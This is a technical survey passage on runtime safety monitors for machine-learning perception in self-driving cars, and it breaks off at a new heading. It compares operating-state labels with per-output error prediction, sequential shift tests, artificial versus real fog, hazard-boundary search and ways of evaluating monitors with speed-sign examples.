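Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020), in *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, do this with a very simple predictor. They sort labelled examples into bins by the component's confidence and record the share of correct answers in each bin. They then look up the share for each new input's bin and average these shares over the batch. They wanted to reduce the work of labelling new test data.

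An engineer can compute the expected accuracy of a batch of 100 answers from the individual estimates, but can't tell from an accuracy of 60% which 40 answers are wrong. Output-level labels therefore contain all the information in dataset-level labels and more, which is a good reason to keep them even if the car only ever uses the average.

The average depends on the accuracy of the individual estimates. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use the component's confidence to estimate performance when true labels arrive late or never, but they assume the confidence is calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, argues that the classifier's outputs are not enough when inputs are too far from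 the training data, because the classifier may give a confident answer for a type of image that was absent from that data.

### How long to wait

A longer window gives a steadier estimate but responds more slowly. Suppose the component's accuracy drops suddenly from 98% to 55% as the car enters fog, and the car should slow down when accuracy over the last $w$ images falls below 70%. To make the task as easy as possible, assume that a perfect error predictor judges every reading correctly and that errors are independent. After $m$ images in fog, the expected accuracy over the window is

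$$0.98 - 0.43\,\frac{m}{w}$$

which falls below 0.70 once about 65% of the window is foggy. The table shows the delay for a camera that supplies ten images per second. It also gives the chance that a window filled entirely with foggy images still has an accuracy of 70% or more, so that the car does not slow down.

| Window | Foggy images needed | Delay | Distance at 90 km/h | Chance of missing the fog |
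|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images | 7 | 0.7 s | 18 m | 27% |
| 40 images | 27 | 2.7 s | 68 m | 4% |
| 100 images | 66 | 6.6 s | 165 m | 0.2% |

The assumptions that make a 40-image window look like a reasonable compromise are too optimistic. Ten images of one sign contain much less information than images of ten different signs. If only different signs counted as independent, and the car passed one every kilometre, it would travel 27 km before the monitor detected the fog. Smaller drops in accuracy are also harder to judge. In a condition with 75% accuracy, which should count as normal, the accuracy measured over even a 100-image window would fall below 70% about one time in ten.

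A state monitor largely avoids this delay, which may be the strongest argument for dataset-level labels. Haze is visible in the first foggy image, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for evidence of errors to accumulate. Engineers have already averaged the component's performance in the laboratory, over 4,110 images for each condition. However, that average applies only to the conditions they tested and to the component as it was at the time.

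A short window can still help correct a state monitor's own mistakes. If the monitor misjudges 8% of images independently, it will misjudge at least two of three consecutive images only about 2% of the time, and waiting for three images delays the decision by a fraction of a second. But if it misjudges a sign because the sign is dull, the next two images probably won't help.

### Forecasting a safety metric

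Sharifi and colleagues predict neither the component's accuracy nor its individual errors. They forecast whether the whole system is about to break a safety requirement, using a safety metric that measures how close it is to doing so. In one of their two case studies, a neural network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline as it taxis along a runway, and the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line. The metric is

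$$y_t = |d_t| - 5$$

where $d_t$ is the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline in metres at time $t$. At 3 metres the metric is −2, and a value of 0 or more counts as a violation. The forecasting model $g$ then estimates the next $h$ values:

$$\hat y_{t+1:t+h} = g(h,\; y_{t-k:t},\; o_{t-k:t},\; x)$$

The model's inputs are the recent values of the metric, the component's recent outputs $o$, and the operating scenario $x$, which includes the angle of the sun and the cloud cover. The number $k$ sets how far back the inputs go. The model doesn't need access to the component's activations or training data, so a company could use it with a component from an outside supplier.

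The forecast is a probability distribution, and the monitor uses its unfavourable tail. If the most likely value two seconds from now is −1 but there is a 5% chance of a value above 0, the monitor can warn. Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models on simulated runs of the aircraft and of a lane-keeping car. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for time series, was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations, which are just far enough ahead for the system to react. They conclude that forecasting is effective for safety monitoring and that its delay and computing needs are acceptable.

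This approach fits the defence of the state monitor, because it ignores harmless errors and focuses on danger to the vehicle. It is less suited to a sign reader. The aircraft can measure its distance from the centreline by GPS, without the camera. The corresponding metric for a speed sign would be the car's speed minus the true limit, which the car can't determine without a reliable map. Where no independent measurement exists, engineers would have to forecast from the component's own outputs, which they don't trust.

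### Sequential tests that limit false alarms

A monitor that repeatedly judges windows also accumulates false alarms. With ten images per second and separate windows of 40 images, a car checks 900 windows per hour. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the driver can expect nine false alarms per hour. A sequential test instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the system runs.

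Podkopaev and Ramdas published such a test in 2022, but it needs the true label of every input. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced the labels with an error predictor. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates outputs with large errors from the rest. In operation, they track the share of outputs whose predicted error is above the cut-off, and raise an alarm when a cautious estimate of the error rate exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

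The difficulty is that some of the flagged outputs are correct. Let $S=1$ mean that the predictor flags an output and $E=1$ that the output is wrong. In a simplified form, the test relies on

$$P(E=1) \;\ge\; P(S=1) - P(S=1, E=0) \;\ge\; P(S=1) - P_0(S=1, E=0)$$

where $P_0$ refers to the labelled data and $P$ to the average in operation so far. The first step is always true, because the errors that the predictor flags can't outnumber all errors. The second assumes that flagged but correct outputs don't become more common in operation. If this assumption holds, the false-alarm limit holds too.

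Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic settings, but haze could cause a large one. If an error predictor flags 2% of signs in clear air and 15% in a light haze that the component handles well, the test will count the extra 13 percentage points as errors and may raise a false alarm. The guarantee is therefore weakest on unfamiliar but harmless inputs, which OOD detectors also handle poorly.

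In tests on four collections of tabular data with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When estimated errors were put directly into the earlier test, it detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error predictors were poor, explaining at most about a quarter of the variation in errors, so a decision about a batch can be based on much weaker individual estimates than a decision about one output.

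Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from census data in one US state and applied them to other states and years. Only 2% of the alarms were false, but the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts. On average, it raised the alarm 427 records after the shift began.

The test can also react more slowly the longer a system has worked well, because it averages over everything since the start. Suppose a car has made 100 readings in clear air with 2% errors and then enters fog, where 45% are wrong. The overall error rate passes 4% after five foggy readings. If the car had made 10,000 clear readings first, it would take 488 foggy readings, even if every error were detected.

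Change detection methods such as CUSUM (cumulative sum) keep a long good record from delaying the alarm. They add up evidence for a change, subtract evidence against it, and never let the total fall below zero. The drawback is that such an alarm will eventually sound by chance, and engineers can only limit how often. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) uses this type of alarm and studies its worst-case delay. It also describes newer monitors that combine a few true labels with artificial ones. A carmaker might get true labels by having people check a sample of images after each drive, which would be too late to help the driver but useful for the safety case.

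Other sequential tests differ mainly in the kind of change they cover. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes a test that needs no true labels but assumes that only the mix of classes changes, as when a car leaves a town and sees more signs for a speed limit of 120. Fog breaks that assumption because it changes the appearance of every sign. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats the test as a series of bets that the risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, no betting strategy makes money on average. If the betting starts with a stake of 1 and the alarm is raised when the total reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In a car, the bets would have to use estimated errors.

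*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends sequential testing to components that keep learning during use, and it uses a component's uncertainty in place of labels. A state monitor would be at a disadvantage there, because each of its labels is based on accuracy that engineers measured on an earlier version of the component.

### An experiment to compare the two labels

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have trained the same monitor on both kinds of label and compared the results. The existing degraded images from the speed-sign experiment can be given both labels. Engineers could then train two copies of one network on them, one to recognise the operating state and the other to predict whether each reading is wrong.

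For the test, the researchers would need series of images in which a car approaches one sign after another in changing conditions, with clear weather as common as it is on real roads. Groß and colleagues' series from the same benchmark would be a good start. The researchers should set both monitors to reduce availability by the same amount, and use the second both for single readings and averaged over a window. They should then count the signs that the car still gets wrong after combining its readings, and measure how long each monitor takes to respond to a change.

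Dataset-level labels are good enough for choosing how to drive if most of the remaining errors occur in degraded conditions and the state monitor responds sooner. A car needs output-level labels if many errors persist in clear weather and the error predictor detects them. The averaged error predictor could replace the state monitor, but only if it detects fog as quickly as a monitor that needs a single image.

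## Do artificial degradations prepare a monitor for real conditions?

A state monitor can respond to the first foggy image only if real fog looks enough like the artificial haze in its training data. Vardal and colleagues trained and tested their monitor on the same 25 combinations of haze and blur, so its 92% accuracy applies only to those combinations. They also spread both effects evenly across each image. A car on the road will also encounter haze and blur at strengths between those tested, new mixtures of the two, haze or blur over part of a sign, real weather, camera faults, and degradations that engineers did not anticipate.

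### Between and beyond the tested strengths

Even for those combinations, 92% may be too high. Vardal and colleagues split the degraded images at random, so for a typical test image, about 19 of the other 24 versions of the same photograph were in the training set. A network trained on a sign in slightly thinner haze can assess the haze more easily than it could on a new sign. Their method allows testing on an external dataset, which would avoid this overlap, but they cross-validated on the same images.

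Haze strengths between the tested ones should be the easiest new conditions for the monitor, because the image changes gradually as the haze thickens. But the monitor still has to identify where the operating state changes. The experiment used haze levels of 0, 0.16, 0.4, 0.64 and 0.8. Suppose the component classifies 78% of signs correctly at 0.4 and 52% at 0.64. If accuracy falls linearly between them, it crosses the 70% threshold at about 0.47. A monitor trained only on those two levels might place the change halfway between them, at 0.52, where accuracy has already fallen to 65%.

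Engineers can find the crossing point with little effort by degrading the same photographs at intermediate strengths. Each new dataset halves the interval containing that point, so four narrow it from 0.24 to 0.015 on the haze scale. Narrowing it much further has little value, because the accuracy measured on 4,110 images has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.013 on that scale.

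New mixtures of degradations are harder for a monitor to handle. If haze alone and blur alone each leave the component 85% accurate, the mixture might leave it 72% accurate, as it would if the two effects were independent, or only 50%. A monitor trained without examples of the mixture has no labels from which to learn the correct figure. Vardal and colleagues avoided this problem by training on every combination in their grid, so their result doesn't show how well a monitor handles new mixtures. They could test this with their existing images by training the monitor on 24 of the 25 combinations, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for each combination.

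### Uneven haze and real fog

An even blur affects the whole picture, but a drop of water on the lens can blur only part of it. In a 32 by 32 pixel image of a sign, the digits might fill 14 by 10 pixels, or 14% of the picture. A drop over that area can make the sign unreadable while the other 86% of the pixels stay the same. A monitor trained on evenly blurred images may classify such a picture as "normal" because most of it is sharp.

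Fog is a better match for the even haze in their experiment, at least on the sign itself. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but all parts of a flat sign are about equally far from the camera. In a standard model of fog, the haze strength for an object at distance $d$ is

$$\epsilon = 1 - e^{-3d/V}$$

where $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which only about 5% of the contrast remains. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a sign has a haze strength of 0.78 at 50 metres, 0.45 at 20 metres and 0.26 at 10 metres. A car at 90 km/h covers the distance from 50 to 10 metres in 1.6 seconds, so the right operating state for reading that sign may change from "stop" to "normal" during a single approach.

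Real fog differs from the artificial version in the background. In real fog, trees 200 metres away would have a haze strength above 0.99 and disappear, but in the artificial images they have the same haze as the sign. If the monitor learned to judge haze partly from the background, it would overestimate the haze on nearby signs and slow the car unnecessarily. At night, fog also reflects headlights, adding glare that the formula doesn't include.

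Tests in real weather could settle how much these differences matter, but in the experiments closest to this method, software added the weather to photographs. They are the speed-sign experiment, Langford's work on behaviour oracles, and Groß and colleagues' tests of uncertainty wrappers.

Older research on image classifiers gives reason for caution, because a state monitor is itself an image classifier. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018), networks trained on distorted pictures outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on, but a network trained on one type of random noise did no better than chance on another type that looks similar to the human eye. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers and found that robustness to artificial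 changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. *On Interaction Between Data Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that training on altered images helps most when the alterations resemble those in the test. This suggests that the realism of the artificial fog matters more than the number of artificial images.

### Monitors on real driving images

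More recently, Salvi and colleagues tested their fuzzy-rule monitor and several others on BDD100K, the collection of real driving images that Herd and colleagues also used. Salvi and colleagues ran an object detector, YOLOv5x6, on these images and recorded where it missed an object. They trained the monitors on 6,127 images and kept 2,626 for validation. Each monitor received the weather, the type of road and the time of day, along with simple measures of image quality such as brightness, contrast and blur. Before the test, they removed images from two sets of conditions in which the detector had been unreliable.

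The table shows how well the monitors identified images with a missed object. The "random" monitor raised alarms by chance. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of alarms that were justified.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Justified alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 46% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 47% |
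| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 48% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 55% |

The naive Bayes monitor and the decision tree were no better than chance, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge. The fuzzy rules had the highest share of justified alarms, but they raised fewer than 100 alarms and caught only about 4% of the errors. The figures allow only a rough comparison, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

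Salvi and colleagues also tested whether the monitors could detect a specific dangerous error, missing a stopped car ahead. Only about a dozen validation images involved this error. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them. The neural network caught about 85%, but it also raised false alarms on 77% of all images, so random alarms at the same rate would have done nearly as well.

The fuzzy monitor had the smallest safety gain in both tests, so these results don't support the claim that it improved safety more than its competitors. Its advantage was that it rarely interfered. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to having already excluded the unreliable conditions, which left little for a monitor to improve. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the detector still missed objects in at least 40% of the remaining images.

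The monitors were trained and tested on real images, so the results don't measure the gap between artificial and real weather, but they do show that a monitor can fail even without that gap. One likely reason is that the monitors received no information about an object's size, its distance or what is in front of it, all of which affect whether a detector misses it. A state monitor would have an advantage because it uses the whole image. Speed signs may also be easier, since each picture contains one large sign.

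### Does only the combined effect matter?

Vardal and colleagues argue that only the combined effect on the image matters, so defenders of the method can reply that the monitor doesn't have to recognise real weather. If engineers cover effects such as blur, noise and colour shifts, they don't have to list the causes.

Salvi and colleagues' results offer some support for this. The detector was reliable in snow on a city street by day but unreliable on a city street on a clear night, when the typical image was very dark and had little contrast. It was also unreliable in one set of overcast daytime images, but reliable in overcast conditions at dawn and dusk. An engineer who listed only bad weather would have included the snow and missed the clear night. However, these conditions come from a few typical examples that the fuzzy monitor learned, and the same monitor predicted poorly on new images.

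The argument holds when two causes produce exactly the same pixels, because neither the component nor the monitor could then respond to them differently. But this rarely happens. Sideways motion smears an image in one direction, so it can erase the vertical strokes of a digit and leave the horizontal ones readable, while an out-of-focus lens blurs both. A monitor that has learned only out-of-focus blur may misjudge motion blur.

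In Dario and colleagues' runway study, frosted blur and defocus blur of medium strength harmed the component about equally, but the OOD detector reacted only to the defocus blur. A state monitor might do better, since it learns from the component's failures, but the result shows that a monitor can detect one kind of blur and miss another.

The defenders' argument therefore assumes that images the monitor assigns to the same state are about equally hard for the component, whether the degradation is artificial or real. Engineers can test this by photographing signs in real fog, rain and spray, letting the monitor sort the pictures by operating state, and measuring the component's accuracy in each group. If it is 75% accurate on 300 independent pictures in the "normal" group, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a few hundred pictures per state would be enough to reveal a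 serious mismatch. If accuracy in that group were 55%, the assumption would have failed for those conditions, however well the monitor did on artificial images.

This test can't cover degradations that nobody has photographed. If a camera develops a fault that leaves stripes across the picture, a state monitor trained on haze and blur still has to output "normal", "restricted" or "stop", because it has no output for "unfamiliar". It might output "stop" because the picture looks badly degraded, or "normal" because the stripes have sharp edges, and nothing in its training determines which. An OOD detector running alongside could flag the stripes as unfamiliar, but it would also raise more false alarms.

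### What more degraded data cannot fix

Some failures would remain even if the artificial degradations were perfectly realistic. For example, a sign reader built for British roads would interpret a sign with the number 50 as 50 miles per hour. In France, a nearly identical sign means 50 kilometres per hour, or 31 miles per hour, so the reader would report the wrong speed limit even though the picture is clear and familiar.

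To see why the monitor cannot detect this, let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct answer and $f(x)$ the component's answer to input $x$. The component's accuracy is

$$A = \sum_x P(X=x)\;P\big(Y=f(x)\mid X=x\big)$$

The monitor computes its warning from $x$ alone, so how often it warns depends only on $P(X)$, the mix of inputs. If $P(X)$ stays the same and only $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the component's accuracy can fall from 98% to zero without any increase in warnings.

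Degrading more photographs doesn't help, because the method gives each altered photograph the same correct answer as the original. An error predictor that uses only the input has the same limitation until someone supplies new labels. For the car in France, checking its GPS position against a map would work and be much simpler. Correct labels can also change in medical data. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so a patient with the same reading of 135/85 now needs a different label.

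Adding more haze or blur datasets also doesn't address errors on clean images, because the clean images that the component misreads are still labelled "normal".

Inputs that an attacker has designed to cause errors need separate tests. A dataset-level label is based on average performance over photographs that nobody chose for their effect on the component. If the component reads 75% of signs correctly in a light haze, the label is "normal" even though it misreads the other 25%, and an attacker needs to find only one sign and one small alteration that produce such an error. An attacker who has a copy of the monitor can also discard any alteration that triggers a warning. Results on haze and blur cannot be used to estimate how often this would succeed, so engineers would have to test it by attacking the component and the monitor together.

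### The cost of covering every combination

Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that realistic applications probably need more than two factors. A grid with five levels for each of the nine degradations in Groß and colleagues' traffic-sign tests would contain

$$5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$$

conditions. With 4,110 photographs per condition, the engineers would have to process about 8 billion images. A classifier for tiny pictures that handles 10,000 a second could do this in a little over nine days. A tenth factor would increase the time to more than six weeks, and the engineers would have to repeat the work whenever they retrained the component. If each condition required a driving simulation lasting five minutes instead, a single run of each of the 1,953,125 conditions would take more than 18 years on one machine.

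Engineers could keep the number of conditions manageable by limiting how many degradations each mixture contains. Only 613 of the conditions involve two degradations or fewer, and 5,989 involve three or fewer. But a car with a dirty lens that meets oncoming headlights on a rainy night faces four degradations: dirt, backlight, rain and darkness. Drawing conditions from weather records, as Groß and colleagues did, also keeps the number of conditions manageable, but it leaves few examples of rare mixtures.

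### Searching for the boundary of failure

Most conditions in a grid are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. A search can concentrate on the boundary between the two, where a monitor is most likely to make mistakes.

One way to direct the search is to use the monitor's own errors. The bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) adapted an earlier framework of this kind for a simulated car that must avoid a parked one. The simulator randomly varies a scene, and each training example is a short sequence of observations that a real car could make, labelled by whether a collision follows a set number of steps later. A decision tree trained on these examples then monitors the simulated car, which brakes whenever the tree raises an alarm. Cases that the monitor gets wrong become counterexamples for the next round of training.

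The framework counts a sequence of observations as safe only if every run of the system that could have produced it stays safe for the whole prediction period. If two situations produce the same readings from the car's sensors and one ends in a collision, the monitor should raise an alarm in both.

Cluitmans tested three scenarios of increasing complexity. In the simple ones, very few collisions occurred with the monitors running, and the alarm rate was stable. In more complex ones, the monitors raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the trees learned details of the training runs that did not apply to new ones. The strict definition may have contributed, since safe and unsafe situations can look alike in more ways in a complex scene. False alarms are also hard to count, because once the car has braked, nobody can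 tell whether it would have crashed.

A larger experiment used MLCSHE ("ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope"), a method introduced in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023). Sharifi's doctoral thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2024), describes the same experiment in more detail. MLCSHE separately varies the driving scenario and what the component reports, without degrading images, to find the combinations that put the vehicle in danger. For example, it can make an object detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, or report a real one in the wrong place.

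The tests used Pylot, an open-source self-driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Seven numbers described the scenario, including the weather, the time of day and the shape of the road. Another 11 described each reported obstacle, with up to two obstacles per run, for a total of 29 dimensions. Even two values per dimension would give more than 500 million combinations. A run counted as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

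Sharifi argues that there is no sharp line between safe and unsafe combinations. CARLA moves pedestrians at random, and two nearly identical combinations can lead to different outcomes because other parts of the vehicle's software also respond unpredictably. MLCSHE therefore looks for places where about 10% of the nearby runs are unsafe. In simplified form, the score for a combination $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \lvert \hat p(c) - 0.1 \rvert$$

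where $\hat p(c)$ is the share of unsafe runs among its neighbours. A low score means that $c$ is close to the boundary.

MLCSHE evolves two populations, one of scenarios and one of component outputs. To score a scenario, it pairs the scenario with several outputs, simulates the pairs, and keeps the best result. It scores outputs the same way. It then combines and mutates good candidates to form the next generation. Splitting the problem this way lets each population search a smaller space. To prevent the search from settling in one region, MLCSHE also keeps a small archive of candidates that differ from one another.

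The researchers compared MLCSHE with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves whole combinations in a single population. They ran ten trials of each method, with about 1,300 simulations, or roughly two and a half days, per trial. The table shows the average number of distinct combinations that each method found near the boundary. The tolerance is the highest score that still counts as "near". Two combinations count as distinct if they differ by more than 10% of the maximum possible distance.

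| Tolerance | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

MLCSHE did much better at the loose tolerances, about equally well at 0.05, and worse at 0.03. The loose tolerances are less demanding than they seem because the boundary is at 10% unsafe runs. A region with no unsafe runs differs from it by only 0.10, so it could count as "near" at a tolerance of 0.20. At 0.01, no method found any regions near the boundary, because 1,300 simulations were too few to estimate the share of unsafe runs that precisely.

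*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* suggests that the genetic algorithm succeeds at 0.03 by thoroughly exploring one small part of the boundary, which would be of little use to a monitor that must cover all of it. The results at 0.05 fit this explanation. When combinations had to differ by more than 30% of the maximum distance to count as distinct, MLCSHE found 7.9 distinct combinations and the genetic algorithm found 3.7.

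The experiment counted points near the boundary but didn't train a monitor on them, so it doesn't show whether they would make a monitor more accurate. Its results indicate which component errors endanger the vehicle, whereas the degraded datasets used for a state monitor indicate which images cause errors. MLCSHE's boundary doesn't depend on a particular version of the component, so engineers could keep it after retraining the object detector, but they would have to measure a state monitor's operating states again.

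DeepJanus, another search method that Sharifi discusses, suits a state monitor better because it tests the component itself. It looks for pairs of similar inputs that the component handles differently, such as two hazy signs when it reads only one correctly. Sharifi objects that such a pair can lie deep inside a region where nearly every input is safe, so it doesn't necessarily mark the boundary. For the sign reader, engineers could avoid this problem by comparing accuracy over all 4,110 photographs at each strength of haze, rather than single images.

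## How to test the monitor on its own

Engineers need to know whether better training conditions have produced a better monitor. The component's 98% accuracy on clean signs doesn't measure this, because the component outputs a speed limit while the monitor outputs an operating state. If the component misreads 70% of signs in thick fog, the monitor could still be perfect by outputting "stop" for every one of those images.

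The component determines which of the monitor's answers are correct. Suppose engineers retrain the sign reader and its accuracy in one combination of haze and blur rises from 68% to 74%. The right label for that condition changes from "restricted" to "normal", so a monitor that used to classify the condition perfectly now gets every image of it wrong. If there are 25 equally common conditions, the monitor's overall accuracy falls by four percentage points because the component improved. Guerin and colleagues stress that a monitor's results are valid only for the component and operating conditions used in the test.

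### Stricter ways to split the data

Vardal and colleagues split their images at random, so the training data included all 25 conditions and other versions of nearly every test photograph. The 92% therefore measures how well the monitor recognises known conditions on known photographs. Cross-validation doesn't remove the overlap if the five parts are also chosen at random, because each part then contains much the same photographs and conditions as the other four.

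The simplest improvement is to split the data by source photograph, keeping all 25 versions of a picture together in either the training set or the test set. The monitor then has to estimate the haze in pictures it has never processed. This test may still be too lenient, because the German photographs come in series of about 30, each showing one sign. The image counts for all seven speed limits are multiples of 30, so the 4,110 photographs probably show only 137 signs. Engineers should keep all the pictures of one sign together, for instance using 110 signs for training and 27 for testing.

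A harder test is to hold out every condition at one strength. For example, engineers could train the monitor without the five conditions with a haze of 0.4, then test it on them to see whether it can interpolate between 0.16 and 0.64. Holding out the thickest haze, 0.8, is harder still, because the monitor has to judge thicker haze than any it was trained on. This split may also leave few training examples of "stop", the most dangerous state, because its three conditions probably combine strong haze with strong blur.

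Next, engineers can hold out a whole type of degradation. They might train the monitor on haze and blur, run the component on images with motion blur or glare to find the correct labels, and then test the monitor on those images. With nine types, they could train on eight and test on the ninth, repeating this until each type has been held out once. They should report the nine results separately, since an average could hide a type that the monitor misses completely.

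The strictest split tests the monitor on real recordings from drives that are not in the training data, ideally in other places and with other cameras. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so engineers have to assign each whole drive to either training or testing. Robotics researchers use a similar split by task. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, evaluates monitors on 600 recorded runs and on tasks absent from their training. It also measures how much of a failed run has passed before the first alarm, which accuracy alone would not show.

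The results of the different splits also help engineers find the problem. If accuracy drops sharply on new signs, the monitor has probably memorised pictures and needs more photographs. If accuracy holds up on new signs and new strengths of degradation but drops sharply on glare, more photographs won't help, and the engineers should add more types of degradation.

### Counting independent cases

The speed-sign test set has 20,550 images, but they come from 4,110 photographs and are not 20,550 independent trials. If a dull photograph makes the monitor overestimate the haze, it will probably do so in several versions of that photograph. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the number of images, $n$, into an effective number of independent ones:

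$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of related images in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between the monitor's mistakes within a group. With five versions of each photograph and a correlation of 0.5, the 20,550 images are equivalent to 6,850 independent ones. If each group instead contains the 150 test images of one of the 137 signs, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 1,290.

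Independence matters most when engineers want to show that misses are rare. Suppose a safety case requires the monitor to miss fewer than 0.1% of unsafe cases. The calculation is the same as for an error-free leaf in an uncertainty wrapper. Since $0.999^n$ falls to 5% at $n = 2{,}995$, engineers need about 3,000 unsafe cases without a miss for 95% confidence. With one miss, they need about 4,740 unsafe cases in total, and with two, about 6,300. Images from clear weather don't count towards these totals.

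The speed-sign experiment had 2,466 test images in the "stop" state. Suppose the monitor had classified all of them correctly. The table shows the highest miss rate that would still be plausible, at 95% confidence, depending on what counts as an independent case.

| Independent case | Number in the "stop" test data | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 2,466 | 0.12% |
| Photograph | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
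| Sign | 137 | 2.2% |
| Condition | 3 | 63% |

The row to use depends on the claim. For new signs in the same three conditions, the cautious figure is 2.2%. Three examples provide almost no evidence about unsafe conditions in general, however many photographs the engineers degrade. The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a random sample of conditions and Vardal and colleagues chose theirs from a grid.

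Small samples also limit what other monitor studies can show. Yang and Wang detected 29 of 31 failures, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 79% to 99%.

### Uncertain labels

The correct answers in the test depend on the component's measured accuracy, so they can be wrong. For a component with 70% accuracy, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.4 percentage points with 4,110 independent images and 9 points with 100. Suppose the component's true accuracy in some condition is 72%. With 100 images, there is a nearly 30% chance that the measured accuracy falls below the 70% threshold and every image of that condition is wrongly labeled "restricted". With 4,110 independent images, the chance is about 0.2%.

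If the photographs show only 137 signs, the margin could be much wider than 1.4 points. It would be 7.7 points in the extreme case where the component reads either all the photographs of a sign correctly or none of them. The true margin lies between these two figures, and engineers can estimate it by repeatedly drawing 137 signs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the accuracy each time.

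Testing the monitor cannot expose a mislabelled condition, because the condition's training and test images share the same label. A monitor that has learned the wrong label is scored as correct on those images. Mislabelling one condition out of 25 affects 4% of the images, which is half the monitor's published error rate.

A cautious rule is to call a condition "normal" only when the component's accuracy is above 70% with 95% confidence. The component would have to get at least 78 of 100 images right, while 71.2% would be enough on 4,110 independent images. This rule reduces availability somewhat, but it gives engineers a reason to collect more data for conditions near the threshold. They should also report the monitor's accuracy with and without those conditions, because confusing a condition with 69% accuracy and one with 71% is a small mistake.

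### Weighing the mistakes

Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, although calling a "stop" condition "normal" is a large mistake. For example, two monitors that each score 92% on the speed-sign test set make 1,644 errors each. One might make all of its errors by calling "normal" images "restricted", which would slow the car unnecessarily on 13% of the normal images. The other might make all of its errors by calling "stop" images "normal", which would let the car drive on as usual in two-thirds of the cases where it should stop.

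A table of true states against reported states, known as a confusion matrix, would reveal the difference at once. Vardal and colleagues do publish one, although the single figure they report for the final monitor is its accuracy. Engineers can summarise the table by giving each kind of mistake a cost:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{s} \pi_s \sum_{a} P(a \mid s)\; c(s,a)$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the share of driving time in state $s$, $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the monitor reports state $a$ when the true state is $s$, and $c(s,a)$ is the penalty for that report. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an unnecessary slowdown and 100 for reporting a "stop" condition as "normal". If the car spends 97% of its time in the normal state and 1% in the stop state, the expected penalty is 0.13 for the overcautious monitor and 0.67 for the other monitor.

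If the stop state holds only 0.1% of the time, the ranking reverses, because the dangerous monitor's penalty falls to 0.07, about half that of the overcautious one. A penalty of 100 is then probably too low for a mistake that could kill someone. Because the ranking depends so heavily on numbers that are hard to justify, engineers should set a separate limit on how often the monitor reports "normal" in the stop state. Fewer slowdowns in clear weather should not compensate for exceeding that limit.

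False alarms can be dangerous too. Yang and Wang point out that a false alarm could make a car brake suddenly on a clear motorway. Guerin and colleagues measured a similar effect in a system for drones that can no longer determine their position. The component searches a camera image for places to land, and the monitor re-examines each place at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects all of them, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute wherever it is.

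This monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when judged by how many unsafe landing places it rejected. When judged by the safety of the place where the drone finally landed, the gain was only 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212. Guerin and colleagues attribute the difference to the harm of rejecting a good landing place when there may be no other. A "stop" warning raises the same problem for a car in a tunnel or in the fast lane.

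### Rare hazards and false alarms

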